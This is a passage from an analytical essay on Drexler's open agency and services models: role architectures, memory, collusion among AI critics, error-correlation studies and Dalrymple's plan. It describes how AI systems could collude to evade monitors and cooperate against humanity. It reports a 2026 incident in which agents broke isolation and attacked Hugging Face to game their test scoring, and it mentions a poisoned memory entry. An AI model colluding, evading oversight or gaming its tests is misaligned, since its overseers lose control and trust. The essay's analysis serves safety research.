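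The commenter preferred repeated feedback. If people compared the same four billion proposals in pairs, they would convey about two billion bits. This calculation leaves out what people write in the prompt and what the planners have already learned about human preferences. But it shows that picking a winner gives people rather little control over the details. In the vaccine project, the officials probably had more influence through prompts and later revisions than through their first choice.

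Two commenters also discussed the problem of scale. One asked how an agency could safely use nanotechnology to reverse ageing when there would never be enough people to oversee every tiny machine. The other replied that AI systems could evaluate the plans against human preferences, since nobody could check terabytes of machine instructions. The first withdrew his objection, saying he had expected actual people to approve each decision. But this answer makes the model faster by letting the automated evaluator do most of the choosing, so people would depend on that evaluator in much the way they would have depended on a unitary agent.

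In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that no single person understands everything about a Moon mission, yet the spacecraft still arrive. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks officials must understand every detail. However, each part of those spacecraft had an engineer who understood it and whom managers could ask. Drexler says his open agency pattern works with superintelligent-level systems in every role. Such an agency might have parts that no person understands, and officials could ask only other AI systems about them.

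People may also give up the choosing because they would rather do something else. An agency can offer them a decision without making them think about it. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recommends Drexler's essay in his newsletter *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026) and considers much of its argument sensible. He also describes setting research agents to work before he goes hiking, and says he will probably build "lieutenant agents" next, to hand out tasks while he sleeps. One person's habits are weak evidence, but Clark is well aware of the risks and is still moving towards having agents assign the work.

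### What the model added to the 2019 report

One commenter wondered what the model added to giving an organisation some AI tools. Drexler had not claimed that the model was especially new. He observed that people often use AI this way already. For example, a system suggests several trips, the traveller picks one and the system makes the reservations. He claimed that the same pattern would work for much larger tasks and much more capable systems.

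The open agency model adds fairly stable patterns of delegation to the organisation described in Drexler's 2019 report. The report proposed, among other things, representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, so that software could match each new task with the most suitable services. Drexler later called this organisation relatively flat. A broad pool of services can supply almost any skill, but it does not determine who approves a plan, who controls the money or who has to notice when something goes wrong. With stable delegation, the same officials can approve successive versions of a plan, and the same monitors can keep reporting to them.

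The 2019 report already described broad systems coordinating narrower ones, and its argument about collusion included competing proposers and critics. The 2023 model joined these pieces into a cycle and gave people a defined role in it. This partly answers Ngo's worry about the overseer, since a powerful service no longer has to coordinate alone.

Clark sees the main value in preparation. He thinks people will have more say over what very powerful systems do if they build the institutions before those systems arrive, and he calls this one of the best defences against human disempowerment. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* more cautiously describes Drexler's work as an attempt to show people what they could build, not quite a forecast or a recommendation. The essay also notes that Drexler says little about some subjects, including when people would want agents anyway.

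The model is still a sketch. It does not specify how many planners are enough, what evidence the critics should see or how much time officials need to make a real choice. Two ministries could both follow Drexler's diagram and build agencies that differed greatly in safety, so anyone testing the idea would first have to fill in these details.

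## General models in specialised roles

The developer of an open agency has to decide which AI systems will fill its roles. Readers of the 2019 report generally imagined a different specialised system for each role. By 2023 a developer could assign every role to the same foundation model, and some readers thought this undermined the services model.

### The objection from foundation models

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the objection in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), although he agreed with much of the report. He had understood it to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task allows. Automation would then spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. Barnett thought this might make sense with tiny training budgets, which were still the norm in 2018, but not when a model needs 10²⁵ arithmetic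 operations to become good enough. It is much cheaper to train one large model on general data and then adapt it to each task.

Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. In his example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Companies might therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything. He left open how quickly, because generality comes in degrees.

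He also expected that only a few firms would be able to afford the best models, so most important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models. A flaw in one base model could then spread throughout the economy. But a few developers are easier to control than thousands, and he thought this roughly offset the danger.

Some of this was compatible with the report. One commenter cited section 21, where Drexler argued that a system with a narrow task can have very broad knowledge. Another remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of the building that houses DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Barnett replied that his point was about costs, which developers can now share across tasks, and that foundation models had made concentration nearly certain, where before it was only possible.

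A third commenter thought the damage was worse than Barnett admitted. On his reading, the services model relied on people reducing their oversight gradually, as they came to trust each part of the system. It also relied on the existing economy staying slightly ahead of general AI, which would leave a rogue system little to exploit. A general model that gets better at everything at once threatens both conditions. He also asked who would develop the thousands of uses for such a model. If the model does it, the result looks like central planning by a single AI. If the company that made the model does it, the company has to become enormous. If every business does it for itself, some will set the model to act autonomously, as people were already trying to do with GPT-4.

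### One agent or many services

Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge, unified system. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in the comments. He wrote that the copies of ChatGPT are identical, with the same memories and largely the same values, and that OpenAI's upgrades reach every copy. People who worried about a single dominant AI had always assumed that it would copy itself. They called it one agent because they expected the copies to coordinate, and Kokotajlo saw little that would divide copies of GPT-4 into factions. He thought GPT-4 was closer to the single-agent end of the spectrum than someone who trusted the 2019 report would have expected.

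Barnett agreed that the identical copies counted against Drexler's model, but argued that GPT-4 did not plot with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. He described it as a bounded service whose values could vary with the prompt. He added that people still divide labour even though human assistants can do many kinds of work. Kokotajlo answered that companies sold language models as services for business reasons, and that the trend was towards agents.

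The shared upgrades do not settle whether the systems are separate, because the separate systems in Drexler's report could also share what they learned. Cars that get the same software update every month are still separate unless they start working together towards a goal.

Kokotajlo raised the more important question of whether a system's goals will be in its prompt or in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that every copy shares. A planner and a critic made from the same model can pursue different goals if those goals come from their prompts, but may pursue the same goals regardless of their prompts if the goals come from the weights. He expected goals to be increasingly in the weights, partly because training would go wrong and partly because companies were deliberately training their models to have stable values.

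Stable values in the weights could also be an advantage. The commenter who thought foundation models invalidated the services model still preferred one law-abiding model that many organisations could fit into their work over everyone training their own.

### What Drexler conceded

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in July 2023, using ChatGPT to write first drafts of the summaries. He said he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that a single general technology now translated, wrote code and answered medical questions. He also conceded that general agents, which he still expected people to build, might be more directly accessible than he had thought.

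The 2019 report argued that a general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services, because its makers would have to pack many different functions into one system. Language models perform many of those functions with a fairly simple design. Drexler granted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively.

Drexler thought language models supported his view that a system can become intelligent without having goals of its own. But he accepted that a model playing a character who wants power effectively becomes an agent that wants power.

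Drexler still held that a general model can fill a focused role. He argued that generality even makes specialisation easier, because a developer can adapt a general model with some further training or just a prompt. He also still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable agency.

Giving general models specialised roles supports the recommendation in Comprehensive AI Services more than its forecast. In 2019, developers got some separation between systems without designing it, because translation and image recognition required different systems. With a foundation model, developers have to add the separation themselves, and they can choose not to.

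### How a role architecture works

*Role Architectures* (March 2023) describes how to give general models specialised roles. Drexler began with two embarrassing failures: Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and DAN, a prompt that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. He blamed them on the way companies used the models. A general-purpose public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types, whereas a model in a role architecture only has to behave acceptably in a particular job.

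A developer gives a general model a specialised role partly through the prompt, which contains instructions, may describe the model as an expert in some field, and may include a rough sketch for it to complete. Further training can add knowledge of the field or reward the desired behaviour. The developer also decides what information the model receives and which actions it can take. Ordinary software then passes the work from one role to another, for example from a proposer to a critic. Drexler considered it most important to limit the stakes of each step, so that a model that occasionally makes serious mistakes can still contribute to a serious project.

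He also wanted models to work in separate episodes, starting each task with the same weights and no record of earlier tasks. This still allows long projects, because a model can write a thirty-year plan in one short episode.

Some tasks need lasting memory. Drexler's example is a system that designs engineering parts and adds each design to a library for later use. He thought this could be acceptable if the memory consisted of understandable pieces of information about particular things, because people could then check where each piece came from and how the system used it, which they cannot do with a model's weights. He admitted that limiting memory in this way might make systems less capable, and he did not know by how much.

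### Why divide work that one model could do

Drexler replied that if a single model can fill all the roles and even help design them, there is no reason to give up the transparency and safety that come with dividing the work.

His answer relies mainly on cost. A company that wants a second opinion from a human expert has to pay a second salary, but getting one from a model may take only a different prompt and more computer time. If a role requires extra training, the developer can spread the cost over many copies of the model.

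Drexler also considered the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, which is that simple, general methods have tended to beat complicated ones. Shah had raised similar doubts about structured systems in 2019. Drexler replied that the lesson is about how to build and train models, not how to organise the work. People can use one model for everything without using the same prompt for everything. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the success of general models that roles are pointless, but it does not show that a divided system will perform as well as an undivided one.

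Using a separate critic takes extra computing time, and the critic also lacks any information the planner had but left out of the written plan. Developers cannot simply fix this by giving the critic the planner's full reasoning, because that would also expose the critic to the planner's rationalisations.

### One model in ten roles

If the health ministry from the vaccine example puts one model in ten roles, some of the separation between the roles remains. The payment system stops the purchasing agent from signing large contracts. The critic sees the plan without the conversation that produced it. The officials can look up which role ordered the filling machine. Ordinary software provides all of this, and it works the same way whether the ministry uses one model or ten.

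But if the ten roles differ only in their prompts and have the same files and tools, the ministry is relying on the model to stay in its role. AISI's tests give good reason not to rely on that. Even with strict permissions, the ten roles share whatever is in the weights, including blind spots and any hidden aim, and they would all have that aim without needing to communicate.

A ministry that uses one model in ten roles can give each role a separate set of powers, but it is unlikely to get ten independent opinions. If it can afford a second model, it should probably use that model as a critic or monitor before using it to draft permit applications.

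Current products offer both kinds of separation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide for its programming tool Claude Code, explains how the main model can hand tasks to helpers. Each helper has its own instructions, tools and permissions, works outside the main conversation, and returns only a summary. A built-in helper that does research for plans cannot write or edit files. Developers can also have a script check each command before it runs and block any that would change a database. This is very close to Drexler's role architecture, although Anthropic recommends helpers to save money and keep conversations uncluttered as well as to enforce limits.

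The default settings provide much less separation: a custom helper uses the same model as the main conversation and inherits nearly all its tools. If the user has turned off permission prompts in the main conversation, a stricter setting for the helper has no effect. Developers can build strong separation with this software, but they have to configure it explicitly.

### Large models directing small ones

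In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler gave another reason to expect divided systems. He argued that large general models would increasingly coordinate smaller specialists, so generality would itself become a specialised role. He compared the general model to the main contractor on an aircraft, which relies on a long chain of suppliers.

The argument starts from the cost of training. The computing power C that training requires grows roughly with the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the amount of training text D. Developers get the best results when they increase D in proportion to N, so

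C ∝ N × D ∝ N²

A model one tenth the size costs about one hundredth as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, for 10 times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each, for 100 times as many.

By the same formula, if each small model gets text in proportion to its size, the 10,000 models together need 100 times as much text as the large one. They can share text, but the more they share, the less they will differ. Drexler acknowledges that someone has to find suitable data and that the necessary experts mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not AI companies. He expects AI assistants to help these experts build their own models.

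Drexler's evidence that this was already happening is thin. One example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain AI models, but Biomni looks more like a general model with many tools than a team of specialist models. For evidence about the wider industry, he relied on a summary that Claude had written from another AI system's research. He had not checked the summary, and told readers not to cite its claims as facts.

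Claude Code's helper for searching code used to run on Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model. It now uses the main conversation's model by default, up to a price limit. This is only one setting in one product, and users can still choose Haiku, but it shows that developers do not always choose the cheaper model for a specialised role.

Using different models for different roles would partly solve the problem of ten roles sharing one set of weights. Drexler also suggests limiting what the coordinating model knows, and giving it access to outside knowledge only when it needs it. But he warns that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could still direct enormous resources, which is much the same worry Ngo had about the overseer service. Drexler also expects models to start exchanging lists of numbers instead of text, which would make it harder for people to see what passes between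 the roles. Being able to see this was one of his main reasons for having roles.

### Memory and separate episodes

Separate episodes make a system much easier to test. If w stands for the model's weights and x for the input, the output is

y = f(w, x)

apart from some randomness. Nothing that happened last month affects it. Once the system has a memory m, this becomes

yₜ = f(w, xₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

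where t numbers the tasks. Each task can now change the memory, and the memory can change every later task. Even with frozen weights, the system may then drift away from the version that passed the tests, which is close to the worry about external memory that Shah raised in 2019.

Claude Code offers such a memory as an option. According to Anthropic, a helper can have a folder that persists between conversations, where it saves patterns and lessons. Claude Code adds up to 200 lines of the main notes file to the helper's instructions whenever the helper starts. The notes are ordinary text, and a team can store them alongside its code where everyone can read them, so they meet part of Drexler's condition for safe memory. But the helper selects what to save, and turning on memory also gives it tools for writing and editing files, even if its job was only to review.

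Suppose the ministry's critic has a memory like this. A supplier's brochure claims that officials have already approved the company's safety record, and the critic saves the claim as a fact. From then on, it checks that supplier less carefully in every new factory plan. Restarting the critic does not help, because it reads the saved claim again, so somebody has to find the claim and delete it.

Models can also acquire a memory that nobody gave them, by reading their own earlier outputs online. In a sarcastic footnote to *Role Architectures*, Drexler imagined companies letting models read the internet while people posted the models' outputs there. A commenter under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* likewise warned that isolating models does not really work if they can browse the live web.

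That commenter wanted developers to break work into the smallest possible steps and erase everything after each one, as large internet companies do with many of their services. He argued that a model with nowhere to store even one bit could not behave differently in use than in training. That claim is too strong, because a model might recognise from the input alone that it is in real use, and its weights could already contain a tendency to behave differently when it does. Erasing the memory stops a system from accumulating bad information or developing a plan over many tasks, but any bad tendency in the weights remains in the next episode.

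Long tasks cause a similar problem even when the agent has no special memory. An agent that works for a month accumulates messages and results, which influence its next step just as saved notes would. For an always-on agent like the ones OpenAI describes, the episode may never end. A developer could divide the month into shorter episodes and pass on only a written record that people can check. The agent would lose whatever the record left out, and customers who like an assistant because it remembers everything may not accept that.

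## Checking untrusted models against one another

Drexler argues that people can gain from having one superintelligent system check another, even though the systems might collude. He says many researchers conclude from the risk of collusion that such checks are useless. He has made his argument in three versions of one text: section 20 of the 2019 report, an expanded version posted online in 2022, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025). In the 2025 version, he recalls that Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

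### What makes collusion hard

The argument is about oracles, Bostrom's term for AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose people had superintelligent oracles and wanted to ask them how to make AI safe. One oracle might give a deceptive answer that served an aim it had picked up in training. People could ask other oracles to check the answer, but those might support the deception. Drexler wants to make such cooperation so difficult that people can trust the combined answer without trusting any single oracle. He assumes that developers can control what information each system receives in training and in use.

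He lists conditions that help collusion, opposite conditions that hinder it, and practical reasons for developers to choose the opposite conditions anyway. This is the list as it stood in 2022:

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Practical reason to prefer the hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
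| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have competing jobs |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels | Components depend less on one another |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly cannot see | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Each system needs only what is relevant to its task |

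Some of these conditions do little without the others. Suppose each of twenty systems independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy. All twenty will join only about 12 per cent of the time, so a conspiracy that needs all of them will usually fail. If any fifteen are enough, it will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because in a large circle a rebel can more easily find enough people for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed with only part of the circle, but any member can reveal a secret.

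Repetition matters because it lets systems reward one another for keeping quiet. Suppose each critic gets 2 points whenever all the critics let a bad plan through. A critic that exposes the plan gets 3 points but nothing afterwards, because the others stop cooperating with it. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected totals are

silence: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

exposure: 3

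A critic earns more points by staying silent when δ is above one third. With only one round, δ is zero, and exposing the plan earns 3 points while silence earns 2. This assumes that the critics care about the points, and much of the dispute over Drexler's argument is about whether they would.

The argument changed a little between versions. In 2019 Drexler listed only five pairs of conditions, leaving out communication, and wrote without qualification that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of systems increases. From 2022 he claimed only that a larger number can make collusion more difficult. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he placed the argument inside his agency architecture and noted in brackets that an oracle's answers may include plans. A second oracle can often check a short factual answer, but a plan for a factory has many more places to hide something, and Drexler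 gives no new argument to cover plans.

He also thinks developers will find the hindering conditions natural to use. His reasons are good for someone designing a careful system to answer important questions. But it is now cheap to use one model in many roles, which gives all of them the same history, and some customers like an assistant that remembers them, which means it makes repeated decisions.

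### What Drexler has to prove

Drexler argues against the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, so he needs to show only that some arrangements would prevent it. He does not accept an example of an arrangement that allows collusion as a counterargument. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions, and in 2022 Drexler had still not seen them stated.

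One commenter found this standard unhelpful because developers have to choose between approaches and so need to know how likely each is to work. He thought that copies of one model would quite probably collude. Drexler agreed that developers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but he suggested ways to constrain them. Developers can limit what the copies tell one another and deny them a shared clock so that they cannot time their actions together. They can also repeatedly restart a copy from a saved state and question it, which makes some deceptions unwise.

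A footnote in the 2019 report considers a much worse case, in which each superintelligent system would infer from tiny clues that others like it exist and reason its way to cooperating with them. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others are unlike them, including judges and competitors with opposed objectives, and would see that deception is risky. This reply is sound if the differences are real, but if the judge is a copy of the system it judges, both will work that out too.

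### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied to Drexler in a comment on the 2022 post. He wrote that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all get a better outcome by cooperating, it takes a certain hubris to imagine that people can get them to defect. The systems might find a strategy nobody had thought of. They might not even need to talk, because each could model the range of systems the others might be and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join this arrangement because they cannot model the systems well enough to be useful partners.

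In the example with the critics, developers decide how many points a critic gets for exposing a plan, but they may not know what the critic values. If the critic gains something worth 10 points to it by staying silent, a reward of 3 points will not get it to expose the plan, even in a single round.

A commenter asked why developers couldn't give some systems the objective of defeating the others. Yudkowsky thought this might work if the objectives were exact opposites, but that nobody could control a system's goals that precisely with current methods. Another commenter expected systems with random goals to fight anyway, because each would want the universe for itself. A third disagreed, in replies that Yudkowsky endorsed. Suppose two systems each value controlling the future at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they get rid of humanity together and then toss a coin for the universe, each has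 an expected value of 0.5. If they fail to cooperate and people switch them both off, each gets 0. Both therefore have a reason to cooperate against humanity, even though they want different futures.

This argument is strong for systems with goals for the whole future. It applies much less to a system whose only goal is to answer the current question, so the dispute depends partly on whether training produces bounded goals. Drexler replied that language models don't fit naturally into Yudkowsky's picture, because developers train them to predict text and not to achieve outcomes in the world. That described the models of 2022 better than it describes agents trained to complete long tasks.

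Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people would use such systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and for building defences that would limit what any later system could do. By this point they were arguing less about collusion than about how much the weaker systems could accomplish and how soon.

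Yudkowsky also objected that AI systems watching one another for deception have to think constantly about minds and deception, and he would rather not build systems that are good at this. This objection would hold even if the systems never colluded. He thought it would be safer, though still likely to end badly, to build one system that thought only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began thinking about minds. He has a point that checking for deception requires this skill. A critic can look for honest mistakes in a factory plan if it knows about things like flood defences, but to look for sabotage it needs to know how a saboteur thinks. But his alternative relies on developers being able to tell what a system is thinking about, which they cannot yet do reliably.

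In a separate exchange with Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, Yudkowsky said that superintelligent systems could well keep a balance of power among themselves, but that people would have no part in it. D'Angelo answered that one could argue something similar about lawyers. Opposing lawyers may well have more to do with each other than with their clients, yet they mostly still argue against each other. But their clients can dismiss them and the courts can punish them, so the comparison holds only if people keep similar powers over the AI systems.

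### Dalrymple's middle position

Dalrymple agrees partly with Drexler and partly with Yudkowsky. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), published under the name davidad, he writes that Drexler has convinced him that people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and large ensembles of systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent. His example of such a game is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other.

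Drexler's list explains why a debate is a bad case. It involves only two systems, and Drexler notes that in one version of the proposal a system debates a copy of itself. Each debater also reads everything the other writes, usually over several rounds. The debaters' opposed objectives are the only condition in the developers' favour, and by Yudkowsky's argument they are not enough unless they are exactly opposed.

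Dalrymple's plan uses a large ensemble to estimate the state of the world, partly to make tampering harder, though he does not say how large. Elsewhere he relies less on AI systems watching one another. Instead, they help with proofs that a separate program checks, so a dishonest system could waste time but could not get a false proof accepted.

### Ten critics

Critics that never collude can still all make the same mistake. Suppose the health ministry has ten critics, each of which misses a bad plan 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

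0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the plan's flaw lies in a blind spot that all ten critics share. The chance that they all miss it is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent, which is more than 8,000 times as high.

Adding another ninety critics would make practically no difference. The last seven of the ten already add rather little, since three critics with the same blind spot would miss 7.6 per cent of bad plans. If the ministry could find three critics that differed enough to halve the shared blind spot, they would miss about 5.1 per cent, almost as few as the original ten.

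The problem gets worse if the planner shares the critics' blind spot. Suppose 5 of every 100 flaws in its drafts fall in the blind spot, and it fixes 70 per cent of the other 95 before submitting a plan. That leaves 5 flaws in the blind spot and 28.5 outside it, so about 15 per cent of the flaws that reach the critics are ones that none of them can detect. A deceptive planner that could locate the blind spot could put every flaw there.

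Letting any one critic stop a plan also means stopping many good plans. If each of the ten wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good plans, again independently, 65 per cent of good plans will face at least one objection, and officials will soon learn to ignore a lone objector. If officials act only when at least three critics object, they will wrongly stop just 7 per cent of good plans. But with independent errors they will miss about 1,600 bad plans in a million instead of 6, and a conspiracy among the critics can succeed even if two of them defect.

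### How similar the mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree one third of the time, but the models agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, against 12.7 per cent for random choices.

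Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated people would choose the same ones. Also, if the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer will appear to share a mistake. But these explanations can hardly account for all the agreement. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

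Kim and colleagues found that a ministry would gain less independence than one would expect by buying its critics from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM than two models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was 6.6 points, and sharing a basic architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

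The same researchers also simulated a job market, a case similar to that of the ten critics. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. With the language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this agreement was presumably correct, because every firm was filling the same job and some applicants did not suit it. But when one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the other nineteen firms could not be relied on to catch the mistake.

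Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects models that judge other models. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, and expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. Correcting for expected agreement matters because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of the questions. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

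The researchers put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, first with multiple-choice options and then without. Nine judge models then marked the open answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were more accurate, but with accuracy held constant the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

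A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues also observed that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge will mark a right answer as incorrect if it would have got the question wrong. For the ministry, this means a weaker critic may object to the best parts of a stronger planner's work.

Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This counts against Drexler's argument, which depends on the systems staying different at superintelligent levels. Both groups used models that are now well behind the best, and they measured unintended mistakes, not collusion. They also tested models as companies had built them. None was a critic deliberately trained on different data or given a different objective, which is what Drexler recommends.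 The results therefore show how little diversity there is among the models companies build, but leave open how much a developer could create.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents cooperated against the people running them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to learn how their tests were scored. Through an oversight, many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another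 way to get a passing score.

Most of the conditions that Drexler expects to hinder collusion were absent. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents with impossible tasks shared an objective. They exchanged messages for days, so their decisions were neither one-off nor isolated, and the messages gave them the shared knowledge that Drexler wants developers to withhold. No agent had the job of catching the others. The attack also did not need every agent to take part. At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious, and the rest carried on. There were many agents, but without the other conditions this only meant more participants in the attack.

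Drexler's list therefore gave reason to expect trouble, so the incident does not refute him, but it counts against his claim that developers can readily put the right conditions in place. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents and failed. In 2022 a commenter had doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models working over the internet, and Drexler replied that this would be a failure of only one mechanism out of six. In July 2026 that mechanism failed and the others were not in place to compensate. Running many copies of one model on similar tasks, as OpenAI did, is an ordinary way to test it.

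In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. The agents in the incident were often not self-interested. METR found that some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. It also found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that joining was unethical and outside their task. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which may explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

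An inclination like this would change the calculation about the critics. A critic that maximizes only its own score will expose a bad plan in a single round, because 3 points are better than 2. If it maximizes the total score of all ten critics, it will keep quiet, because 20 points for the group are better than 3. Developers who train their models to be good teammates may therefore want to train their critics separately.

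The incident gives less support to Yudkowsky's idea that systems could coordinate without talking, because these agents talked constantly. METR thinks that together they reached some goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Limiting communication still seems well worth the effort for systems at this level.

METR's investigators themselves had to use models to check models, because three people had six days on site to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. When another Sol agent reviewed the same behaviour, it suggested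 that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out and was not confident that the investigators would have noticed.

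## The Open Agency Architecture: planning against a formal model of the world

When AI models act as critics, someone still has to decide whether to believe them, as METR found with Sol. In the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple gives part of that decision to a proof checker, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from earlier ones.

Dalrymple published the plan on 20 December 2022, two months before Drexler's post on the open agency model, according to *Open Agency Architecture*, an index page on LessWrong, the online forum where both men posted. The page credits the plan to both of them, which probably made the two proposals harder to tell apart. They were colleagues at the time. Dalrymple's CV lists a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2021 to 2023, and *Eric Drexler*, a short profile by Forethought, describes Drexler as a former senior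 research fellow there. Kolly and Segerie report in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, that he took the name and many of the broad ideas from Drexler.

Dalrymple began his fellowship with metaethics, hoping to align AI with moral truth, if there is any, and then turned to safety engineering. His plan requires much less than alignment with moral truth. In the post, he asked how to build an AI system that could, without creating a worse danger, end the "acute risk period", the time when somebody might build an AI that destroys humanity.

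### Building the model

Dalrymple separates three jobs: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting. The game-playing program MuZero already plans against a model it has learned, and Dalrymple guessed that it could still beat GPT-4 at Go. However, MuZero's developers did not try to make its model readable, and Dalrymple's plan depends on people reading the model that the system plans against.

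AI services called modellers read the scientific literature and write a model of the world in a formal language. People review each change, much as programmers review one another's code, so that someone understands every part of the finished model. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a cross between Google Earth and elaborate video games, with different scientific laws at different scales. If a robot shares a room with a chemistry experiment, the model includes the chemistry because the experiment might cause an explosion. Otherwise, it can usually leave out the molecules. Software records who approved each piece, where people defer to others' expertise and where they have agreed to disagree.

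Some modellers look for mistakes by searching for sequences of events that the model allows but that would astonish a person. For example, if the model of a factory allows a sealed tank to empty itself overnight, the model is missing a physical law.

Other services, called elicitors, help people state what they want in the language of the model. Some elicitors search for futures that people would hate even though they meet every stated condition. Most conditions prohibit things, such as raising anyone's chance of dying, but a few describe what the system should accomplish.

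### Credal sets

Scientists often cannot justify a single probability for an event. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that people use together in such cases. Suppose experts disagree about the river beside the health ministry's proposed vaccine factory:

P(flood within 20 years) = anything from 0.01 to 0.08

highest risk the ministry accepts = 0.05

The site fails because the set includes probabilities above 0.05. An official who used the midpoint, 0.045, would have approved it. If flood defences cut the risk to a tenth of its original level, the range becomes 0.001 to 0.008 and the site passes.

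In general, if K is the credal set and π is a policy, π passes when

min over P in K of P(conditions hold | π) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the risk that people will accept. The policy has to be safe enough under every distribution in the set, including the least favourable one.

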